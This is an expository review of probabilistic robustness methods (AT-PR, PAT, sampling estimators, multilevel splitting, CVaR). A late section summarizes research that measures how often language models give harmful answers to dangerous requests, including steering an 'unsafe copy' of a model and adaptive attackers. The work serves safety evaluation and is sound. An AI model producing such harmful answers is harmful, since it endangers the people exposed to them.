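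A limit on the loss also limits the error rate only loosely. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, so a mean clean loss of 0.3 guarantees an error rate of at most $0.3/\ln 2$, or 43%, though the actual rate is usually far lower.

### AT-PR and the widest region of failures

The weighted sum, TRADES and DALE all balance clean performance against a damaging perturbation, without accounting for how many other perturbations also cause failures. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) explains how adversarial training for probabilistic robustness (AT-PR) differs, using a landscape in which height is the loss. PGD searches for the tallest peak, while AT-PR searches for the widest one to reduce the share of perturbations that cause failures.

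Suppose the perturbation is a single number, uniform between −1 and 1. The network fails between 0.50 and 0.52 with a loss of 5, and between −0.9 and −0.5 with a loss of 1. A perfect PGD search would find the first interval, which contains 1% of the perturbations. AT-PR would train at −0.7, the middle of the second interval, which contains 20%.

The search problem is to find a perturbation $\delta$ in $\Delta$ and the largest radius $k$ such that the network misclassifies everything within distance $k$ of $x+\delta$. No formula solves this for a deep network, so AT-PR approximates it:

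1. Run PGD from many random starting points, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps, and collect the perturbations that cause errors.
2. From each one, search for the decision boundary to estimate how far the surrounding region of failures extends.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest region around it, and update the network on that one alone.

The published settings are ten candidates per image, 7 to 12 PGD steps for each and at most 20 iterations of the boundary search. If every candidate comes from its own run, PGD takes about 95 gradient computations per image before counting the boundary search, compared with ten in the usual adversarial training. *PRBench* also says that the method sacrifices training efficiency.

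With enough starts, the search will find every peak, but ten may not be enough. If a random start leads to a given peak with probability 30%, ten starts find it 97% of the time. At 10% they find it 65% of the time, and at 1% only 10% of the time. Missing some peaks matters less if more starts lead to wide regions of failure than to narrow ones, as one might expect.

A region's radius is a rough proxy for its share of the perturbations. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 90% of another's radius has only about $10^{-141}$ of its volume, so the largest ball of failures can be a negligible part of all the failures. With a single flat decision boundary, AT-PR and PGD should choose the same perturbation, because the point deepest inside the region of failures also has the highest loss. The two methods can differ only where the boundary bends or the failures form several regions.

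One argument for AT-PR is that it should generalize better than PGD because its training perturbations are more like natural ones. The supporting bound adds to the training error the total variation distance between the training and natural perturbation distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If every training perturbation causes a failure but only 1% of natural ones do, that distance is at least 0.99, so the bound is almost uninformative for both methods.

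In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models on common image datasets. They report that their method improves probabilistic robustness more than worst-case adversarial training does, and more consistently across inputs, with a smaller loss of generalization.

A later paper, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), which two of the same researchers co-wrote, gives less support to these claims. It compares AT-PR with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two architectures for each dataset. AT-PR had lower clean accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other under the mildest random noise tested, and AT-PR was ahead by 0.3 to 2.6 points under the strongest.

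### Two distributions and a bound

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), the method that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir propose, starts from two probability distributions over images $z$. The distance distribution favours images close to the original $x$, and the victim distribution favours images on which the network has a high loss for the true label:

$$p_{\text{dis}}(z)\propto e^{-c_1\|z-x\|^2},\qquad p_{\text{vic}}(z)\propto e^{c_2L(\theta,z,y)}$$

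The distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian around $x$. Multiplying it by $p_{\text{vic}}$ and rescaling gives the adversarial distribution $p_{\text{adv}}$, which favours images that are both close to $x$ and damaging. PAT is based on the intuition that pushing $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ apart leaves fewer such images.

To turn this into an objective, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove an upper bound on the probability of failure when $z$ comes from $p_{\text{dis}}$:

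$$\mathbb{P}[\text{failure}]\;\le\;\frac{\ln Z_{\text{vic}}-H(p_{\text{dis}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})}{\gamma_*}$$

Here $Z_{\text{vic}}$ is the constant that makes the victim distribution integrate to 1, $H$ is the entropy, and $\gamma_*$ is the lowest value of $c_2L$ on any misclassified image. Almost everything in the bound cancels.

1. By the definition of relative entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})=-H(p_{\text{dis}})-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[\ln p_{\text{vic}}]$.
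2. Since $\ln p_{\text{vic}}=c_2L-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$, this equals $-H(p_{\text{dis}})-c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[L]+\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$.
3. Put this into the numerator. The entropy and $\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ drop out, and what remains is $c_2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[L]$.
4. On a misclassified image $L\ge\ln 2$, so $\gamma_*\ge c_2\ln 2$.
5. The factor $c_2$ cancels as well:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{failure}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[L]}{\ln 2}$$

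This is Markov's inequality applied to the cross-entropy loss. The published appendix contains the third step, but the paper doesn't give a value for the positive constant $\gamma_*$. Minimizing the bound's numerator means minimizing the average loss under Gaussian noise, as noise training does.

The bound is loose. In the earlier example with 100 perturbations, the mean loss of 0.185 guarantees only that at most 27% of them cause failure, while the true share is at most 5%. The mean loss at an input would have to be below 0.007 to guarantee a tolerance of 1% there.

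The term $-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ cancels with the same term of opposite sign in the relative entropy, so the full objective depends on the loss only under $p_{\text{dis}}$. The term therefore can't act as the global regularizer that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe, which would stop the network from moving its weaknesses just outside the neighbourhood of $x$. Their abstract also calls $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})-\ln Z_{\text{vic}}$ by itself a lower bound on robustness, which is true only after the entropy and $\gamma_*$ are put back. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the entropy term alone contributes about 2,700, while a probability can't exceed 1.

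### Sampling failures and weighting them down

PAT uses importance sampling to estimate the average loss under Gaussian noise. It draws from the adversarial distribution, where damaging images are more common than in plain Gaussian draws, and corrects for this with weights. Because $p_{\text{adv}}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{dis}}\,e^{c_2L}$, a weight proportional to $e^{-c_2L}$ cancels the factor $e^{c_2L}$. The constants of proportionality are unknown, so the algorithm divides each weight by the sum of all the weights (self-normalization).

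For example, suppose 99% of the noisy images have a loss of 0.1 and 1% have a loss of 5, and $c_2$ has its published value of 0.42. The adversarial distribution raises the high-loss group's share from 1% to about 7%, and the weights then reduce its influence back to 1%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the gradient converges to that of noise training as the number of samples increases.

They describe the weights as a penalty on extreme adversarial examples that keeps training from concentrating on the worst case. But in the exact method, the weights only undo the oversampling, so a rare failure counts exactly as much as in noise training.

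CVaR treats losses in the opposite way, since it discards all but the largest. The table gives the weights for three samples with losses of 0.1, 1 and 5:

| Loss | Exact PAT weights | Practical PAT weights | CVaR, tail share 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 33.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.8% | 33.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 33.2% | 100% |

The columns don't measure emphasis directly, because PAT finds its samples by search and CVaR draws them from the noise. Even allowing for this difference in sampling, exact PAT minimizes the mean, while CVaR minimizes the mean of the tail, so PAT has no parameter that corresponds to $\rho$.

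### What the practical version changes

The exact method needs many samples for each image. To save computation, the practical method draws one sample per image and normalizes the weights across a batch of 256 images. This breaks the correction because the missing constants differ from image to image. Without them, the weights would nearly remove the hardest images from training. An image with a loss of 5 would get about an eighth of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

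Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prevent this by replacing $c_2$ in the weights with a smoothing factor $\beta=0.001$. The weight becomes proportional to $e^{-0.001L}$, so even losses of 0.1 and 10 get weights that differ by only 1%. Damaging images are still oversampled, but the weights hardly correct for it.

They work out that, if the sampling is exact, this version essentially minimizes the tilted loss at $t=c_2-\beta=0.419$, with a slight reweighting of the images. In the example with 100 perturbations, the tilted loss at this setting is 0.297, compared with a mean of 0.185. The practical method therefore gives rare failures more influence than noise training does. The tilted loss is never below the mean, so replacing the mean with it in the Markov bound gives a valid but looser bound.

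The published settings don't produce exact samples, however. The sampler starts from a random image and takes 100 gradient steps of size 0.3, with some Gaussian noise added at each. Langevin sampling from $p_{\text{adv}}$ at this step size would need noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.3}\approx0.77$, but the setting is 0.001. With so little noise, the sampler behaves like an optimizer and settles close to a minimum of $c_1\|z-x\|^2-c_2L$. At such a point, ignoring the limits on pixel values,

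$$z-x=\frac{c_2}{2c_1}\nabla_zL(\theta,z,y)=0.7\,\nabla_zL(\theta,z,y)$$

Larger noise wouldn't help at these settings. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, but with $c_1=0.3$, the distance distribution has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel value before it is cut off at the ends of that range. Faithful samples from this distribution would therefore mostly be noise.

PAT as implemented is close to ordinary adversarial training, but with a soft penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. The perturbation is largest where the loss is steepest, and it can exceed 8/255.

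### The experiments

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tested PAT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two architectures, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2. They drew 100 random perturbations per image at four scales from 0.1 to 0.2 and recorded the share that the network classified correctly. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this share was 95.26% at scale 0.1, although its clean accuracy was 82.00%. The figures therefore seem to cover only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. If so, multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all image–perturbation pairs where the network is right both with and without the perturbation. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with those products in the last two columns:

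| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | All images, 0.1 | All images, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% | 76.5% | 62.8% |
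| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

CLP, or clean logit pairing, is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty on differences between the network's raw outputs.

PAT had the highest accuracy under noise for both datasets, both architectures and all four scales. At scale 0.1, its lead over PGD training was at most 1.5 points. At 0.2, it reached 12.9 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (59.78% versus 46.90%). Over all images, PAT still led in all four settings at scale 0.2, but CLP led in all four at 0.1.

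Training this way gave less worst-case robustness than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 13 to 15 points lower, though Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the decrease nominal.

PAT's advantage is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the baselines were trained on perturbations of at most 8/255, or 0.031, while the tests used scales three to six times as large. PAT has no hard limit, so it may do better at scale 0.2 because it trained on larger perturbations. PGD training at a larger radius would have tested this. Second, the comparison omits noise training, which minimizes PAT's exact objective with one random draw per image. PAT takes 100 gradient steps per image before each update, which requires about nine times the computation of ten-step PGD training and about 100 times that of noise training. On CIFAR-10, 100 passes at seven minutes each take nearly 12 hours on one graphics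 card.

### The test of the weights

To isolate the effect of the weights, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained PAT without them and also added them to ordinary PGD training. These are the accuracies under noise of scale 0.2:

| Dataset and network | PAT, no weights | PAT | PGD | PGD with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 80.62% | 77.03% | 75.97% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.25% | 82.19% | 79.98% | 80.62% |
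| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83% | 59.78% | 46.90% | 47.92% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 63.98% | 67.12% | 58.99% | 62.21% |

They conclude that the weighting is essential to PAT and consistently improves PGD training. But PGD training did worse with the weights at every noise scale for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100, the weights raised accuracy under noise by 3.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points.

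The weights also seem unlikely to have such effects. With $\beta=0.001$, they differ by at most about 1% unless some losses are well above 10. They add up to 1, so the average size of the update stays the same. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The results for the single-step fast gradient sign method support the same conclusion. For WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10, adding the weights raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63%, and accuracy under noise of scale 0.2 from 21.04% to 74.40%. Training with this method can collapse suddenly, after which the network resists the single-step attack but not stronger ones. The weights are nearly equal, so they are unlikely to prevent such a collapse, and on CIFAR-100 the same network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD with or without them.

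## Measuring how often a model fails under perturbation

Researchers score networks on random perturbations with two different measures, and the better network by one can be the worse by the other. Both start from the share $s(x,y)$ of perturbations, by probability, on which the model misclassifies the input $x$ with label $y$. The first measure averages this share over all inputs:

$$\text{average accuracy under perturbation} = 1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[s(x,y)\big]$$

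The second is the share of inputs at which the model stays within the tolerance:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[s(x,y)\le\rho\big]$$

### Two measures, two rankings

Suppose that model A fails on 2% of the perturbations of every input. Model B fails on every perturbation of 10% of inputs and on no perturbation of the other 90%.

| Model | Average accuracy under perturbation | ProbAcc(0.01) | ProbAcc(0.02) |
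|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Model A makes a fifth as many mistakes as B, but it misses the 1% tolerance everywhere. At a tolerance of 2% it passes everywhere. The two measures are linked, because the average accuracy is the mean of ProbAcc over all tolerances:

$$1-\mathbb{E}[s]=\int_0^1 \mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)\,d\rho$$

Tolerances up to 1% therefore contribute at most one percentage point to the average, so the average is a poor guide to performance at strict tolerances. An average error of $e$ guarantees only that ProbAcc(ρ) is at least $1-e/\rho$. For this bound to guarantee a ProbAcc(0.01) of at least 90%, the average error would have to be 0.1% or less.

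The accuracy ranking of real networks can also change with the tolerance. In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, the ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 91.31% under random perturbation, compared with 84.15% for the PGD-trained one. It still led at a tolerance of 5%, with 84.20% to 82.90%, but trailed at 1%, with 79.17% to 82.32%.

Papers also define failure differently. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) count a failure whenever the perturbation changes the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues object that a network which always gives the same wrong answer would score perfectly, so they compare the answer with the true label. *PRBench* also uses the true label, but it excludes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, so its figures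 aren't comparable with those of Robey and colleagues.

### Testing one input

Nobody can compute $s$ exactly for a deep network, but estimating it takes only three steps:

1. Draw $n$ independent perturbations from $\mathfrak{r}$ and run the model on each perturbed input.
2. Count the failures, $k$.
3. Find the largest $s$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least 5%. This is a 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate.

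If a model fails on none of $n$ random perturbations of an input, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that input is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$. For 100 perturbations the bound is 3.0%, and a single failure raises it to 4.7%. So 100 perturbations are too few to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

A simpler test skips the third step and passes the input if $k/n\le\rho$, which allows one failure in 100 draws at a 1% tolerance. An input with a true failure rate of 2% then passes with probability

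$$0.98^{100}+100\times0.02\times0.98^{99}=0.133+0.271\approx 40\%$$

Model A would therefore appear to have a ProbAcc(0.01) of about 40%, although the true figure is zero. Correcting this requires more draws per image, not more images, because the same error occurs at every image.

Certifying a 1% tolerance with 95% confidence takes 299 draws without a failure, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. The table compares the two tests.

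| True failure rate | Passes with at most 1 failure in 100 | Passes with no failure in 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 22% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4% | less than 0.0001% |

The test hardly ever certifies an input that violates the tolerance, but it also fails to certify many that meet it. If the model fails on 0.5% of an input's perturbations, the input is well within the tolerance but gets a certificate only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 draws raises this to 32% at the same confidence. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence that an input violates the tolerance.

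The confidence level applies to each input separately. If 10,000 test images each had a failure rate just above 1%, about 500 of them would get a certificate by luck. A tester would need 1,215 failure-free draws per image to be 95% confident that every certificate is right.

The number of draws needed also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality is popular because it is simple and holds for any bounded quantity, but it allows for the largest possible variance, and rare failures have very little. Even with no failures, it takes 14,979 draws to certify a failure rate of at most 1%, about 50 times as many as the exact calculation. The exact bound assumes that $n$ was fixed in advance, so a tester who checks the count along the way and stops when it looks good enough needs a different bound. Some of the estimators that *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* surveys use an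 adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, in one case with an early-stopping rule.

Average accuracy is far easier to measure because one random perturbation per input is often enough, as in noise training. For model A and 10,000 test images, the standard error of this estimate would be 0.14 percentage points.

Plain sampling takes too long for very strict tolerances. Checking a tolerance of one in a million requires about three million failure-free draws per image, or about 30 billion for the CIFAR-10 test set.

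### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reach small probabilities by breaking one rare event into a chain of common ones. They start by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a score that shows how close the model is to a mistake. If $z_i$ is the network's raw output for label $i$, the score is

$$g(\delta)=\max_{i\ne y}\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

which is negative while the true label leads and reaches zero at a failure. For any rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, the failure probability is then a product, with $L_0=-\infty$:

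$$\mathbb{P}[g\ge0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}\big[g\ge L_k\mid g\ge L_{k-1}\big]$$

If 10% of perturbations score above −12, 10% of those score above −9, and so on through six levels up to 0, the failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. No step involves an event rarer than one in ten. The technique dates to Kahn and Harris (1951), and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes that a version of it is also called subset simulation.

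The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from $\mathfrak{r}$ and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share of the scores, say 10%, lies above it. If this level would be above zero, use zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of scores at or above the level.
4. Discard the perturbations below the level and copy random survivors until there are $N$ again.
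5. Move each copy by a number of small random steps, so that the copies spread out. For a uniform $\mathfrak{r}$, the algorithm accepts a step if it stays inside the perturbation set and above the current level, and otherwise leaves the copy where it is.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop once the level is zero.

If a model has no failures around the input, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore set a smallest probability of interest, $P_{\min}$, and return a failure probability of zero when the running estimate falls below it. With $P_{\min}=10^{-9}$ and 10% of samples kept at each level, the procedure stops after ten levels.

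With $N=1{,}000$ and independent samples, each factor of 10% would have a relative standard error of 9.5%, and the product of six such factors, one in a million, would have an error of about 23%. If each copy takes ten steps per level, the whole run needs around 51,000 forward passes, while plain sampling would need more than 18 million for the same precision. In practice, the copies are still partly alike after ten steps, so the real error is larger, though taking more steps reduces it.

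The method needs no gradients or knowledge of the network's structure, and it produces real examples of failures. A result of zero is only an estimate, though, because the copies move towards failure through perturbations with steadily rising scores. They can all miss a narrow region of the wrong class inside an otherwise safe one.

### Estimators that look inside the network

Splitting treats the network as a black box, while later methods also use its weights or gradients. According to the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Tit, Furon and Rousset built a highly efficient estimator by combining fast gradient computations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the gradient to choose long, useful moves instead of small random ones.

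*PROVEN* (2018) computes a guaranteed upper bound on how often a model fails, without sampling. It builds on existing worst-case certification methods, which find a linear function $b+a\cdot\delta$ that never exceeds the true label's lead over another label for any perturbation $\delta$ in the perturbation set. For the box of radius $\varepsilon$, the lowest value of this function is $b-\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|$. If this is positive, no perturbation in the box can put the other label ahead.

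Now let the entries of $\delta$ be independent random numbers between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ with mean zero. Most of the terms in $a\cdot\delta$ then cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}[b+a\cdot\delta\le0]\le\exp\Big(-\frac{b^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum_i a_i^2}\Big)$$

If all 3,072 weights have the same size, this certifies a failure rate of at most 1% at a radius 18 times the worst-case certified radius. The actual gain is smaller because the linear function is valid only inside the box it was computed for and fits the network less closely as the box grows. *PROVEN* reports much larger certified radii than the worst-case analysis, even when the permitted risk is small, with almost no extra computation. The guarantee depends on the noise having the assumed form, and a loose linear function can make a safe input look unsafe.

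The guide notes that this literature has no standard benchmark for comparing estimators and no agreed reference values that would be practical to compute. *PRBench* fills only part of this gap, since it compares training methods rather than estimators. Of the 15 entries in the guide's table, 12 deal only with image classification. The guide also notes that safety is a property of a complete system. A car or a power plant has backups and human oversight, and engineers would have to carry the uncertainty of each estimate through a model of all these parts. Most estimators provide a confidence measure, but the guide lists how to combine these measures rigorously as an open problem.

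### Checks to run beside a random-draw test

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate is a poor guide to how a model handles attacks. The CVaR-trained network of Robey and colleagues met the 1% tolerance on most images but almost always failed under PGD. A box of half the width around a CIFAR-10 image has about $10^{-925}$ of the full box's volume. A model could fail everywhere in the smaller box without a random test ever showing it, and PGD might find a failure there within a few steps.

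An adversarial test needs more than one attack, because the apparent robustness of the CVaR-trained network in *PRBench* disappeared when the attack changed. The benchmark's PGD-trained network, by contrast, had similar accuracy under two attacks, with 49.46% under 20-step PGD and 46.34% under AutoAttack.

A test at one radius can also hide most of the difference between networks. At radius 0.03, the benchmark's networks trained ordinarily, on uniform noise, and with PGD all averaged between 97.6% and 99.7% accuracy on the images they classified correctly when clean. At radius 0.12, their accuracies were 47.07%, 70.48% and 94.85%, respectively. The test at 0.12 is far more informative for anyone who expects noise to exceed the training radius.

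*PRBench* repeats the test with Gaussian and Laplace noise, but the same nominal setting can mean noise of a different size for each distribution. At a setting of 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy was 61.65% under uniform noise and 44.2% under Gaussian noise. At 0.08, Gaussian and Laplace noise gave 61.88% and 60.98%, almost the same as uniform noise at 0.1, and the network trained on uniform noise shows the same match. When thousands of pixels change independently, their combined effect is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution for each pixel, so these three tests are nearly one test at different strengths. A change in lighting or a blur, which alters many pixels together, would better test whether a result depends on the noise distribution.

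### Rare failures of language models

The same problem arises for language models, though the randomness has a different source. A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst query among many from the worst few in a small test. For each query they compute the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, and turn it into a score:

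$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi+b$, once $\psi$ is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of $b$.) Since $a$ is negative, each tenfold increase in $n$ raises the score by a fixed amount and so multiplies $\ln p$ by a fixed factor.

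For example, suppose the line gives $p=10^{-6}$ for the worst query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Someone who repeated that last query a hundred times would then be likely to see a behaviour that looked negligible in the test.

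Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

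The method's forecasts were also within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually useful but occasionally very wrong, perhaps because it fits the line to only ten points. It did better at predicting what share of queries would exceed a set probability. Using 1,000 test queries, its average error on that task was 0.76 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method.

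Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers excluded substances where a query in the test had already succeeded more than half the time.

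The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and all of them assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates this assumption, just as an attacker who searches for perturbations violates the assumption of random noise.

Estimating $p$ for a single query by repeated sampling is expensive when $p$ is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the average difference between its activations on unsafe and safe examples. They draw $k$ answers $a_i$ from the unsafe copy and correct for the change:

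$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(a_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(a_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[a_i\text{ is harmful}]$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy makes each such answer 1,000 times as likely. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $50\times0.001/500=10^{-4}$. With plain sampling, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 samples would be harmful.

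Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it works poorly in high dimensions. When the copy's distribution is far from the original's, a few answers with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues keep the two close by mixing the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original after the first few words. They report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check is least reliable when harmful answers are rare, which is when the method is most useful. The brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per query, and at a true rate of one in 10,000, that many samples would contain no harmful answer 37% of the time.

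They also show that a single answer per query can be very misleading. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of two models reversed after about 1,000 samples.

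An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even its rare mistakes can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge's error rate has to be well below the failure rate it is meant to measure.

Rewording a request, even without trying to bypass the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues combine the estimates for many queries, again with extreme value theory, to predict average and worst-case risk on untested queries.

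## Balancing across examples, groups and domains

The forecasts of rare language-model failures concerned the worst query among many, not the worst perturbation of one query. Training objectives can shift in the same way. What varies may be the training example, the group it belongs to, or the domain, meaning the setting that produced the data, such as one hospital or one camera. Each time there is a choice between the average, the maximum and something in between. These are typical objectives, with a superscript for whatever varies inside the tail:

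| What varies | Objective to minimize |
|---|---|
| Perturbation of one input | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}^{\delta}_{\rho}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]$ |
| Training example | $\mathrm{CVaR}^{(x,y)}_{\rho}\,\ell(h(x),y)$ |
| Group $g$ | $\max_g R_g(h)$ |
| Domain $e$ | $Q^{e}_{\rho}\,R_e(h)$ |

Here $R_g$ and $R_e$ are the expected losses on group $g$ and in domain $e$.

It matters a great deal where the tail sits. Take four inputs with four equally likely perturbations each, and a tail share of 25%, so that the tail is the worst one of four:

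| Input | Losses of an even model | Losses of an uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Tail mean within each input, averaged over inputs | 4 | 1 |
| Tail mean over inputs, by each input's mean loss | 1 | 4 |

Both models have a mean loss of 1, but the two objectives rank them in opposite orders. The objective that uses the tail within each input favours the uneven model, which fails on the fourth input every time, while the one that uses the tail over inputs favours the even model, which fails on every input a quarter of the time. If the inputs are patients, the training objective for perturbations can therefore favour a model that always misdiagnoses one patient, as long as it does well on the others.

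### The worst reweighting of the training data

CVaR over examples leaves out the perturbations and averages the worst share $\rho$ of the $n$ training losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it as a choice of weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\rho n},\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1$$

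Ordinary training gives every example the weight $1/n$. Here the weights can vary, but none may grow by more than a factor of $1/\rho$, the same limit as for the opponent who reweighted perturbations. This is a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the highest expected loss over a set of distributions around the training distribution.

$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$ is attractive because it is an upper bound on the average training loss of any group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the data, even if nobody has identified the group. Spreading the weight evenly over such a group gives each example at most $1/(\rho n)$, so this weighting is one of those over which the maximum is taken. Smaller groups have no such guarantee, because other examples in the tail can dilute their losses.

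### Why the 0-1 loss undoes it

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $r$ of the examples. Under the 0-1 loss, the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the errors. If $r\ge\rho$, they can take all of it. If $r<\rho$, they can take $r/\rho$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = \min\{1,\ r/\rho\}$$

This CVaR depends on the classifier only through its error rate $r$, and it never falls as $r$ rises. At $\rho=0.1$, a classifier with 4% errors has a CVaR of 0.4 and one with 6% errors has 0.6. So the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai and colleagues prove that if this lowest error rate is below $\rho$, the two objectives have the same minimizers.

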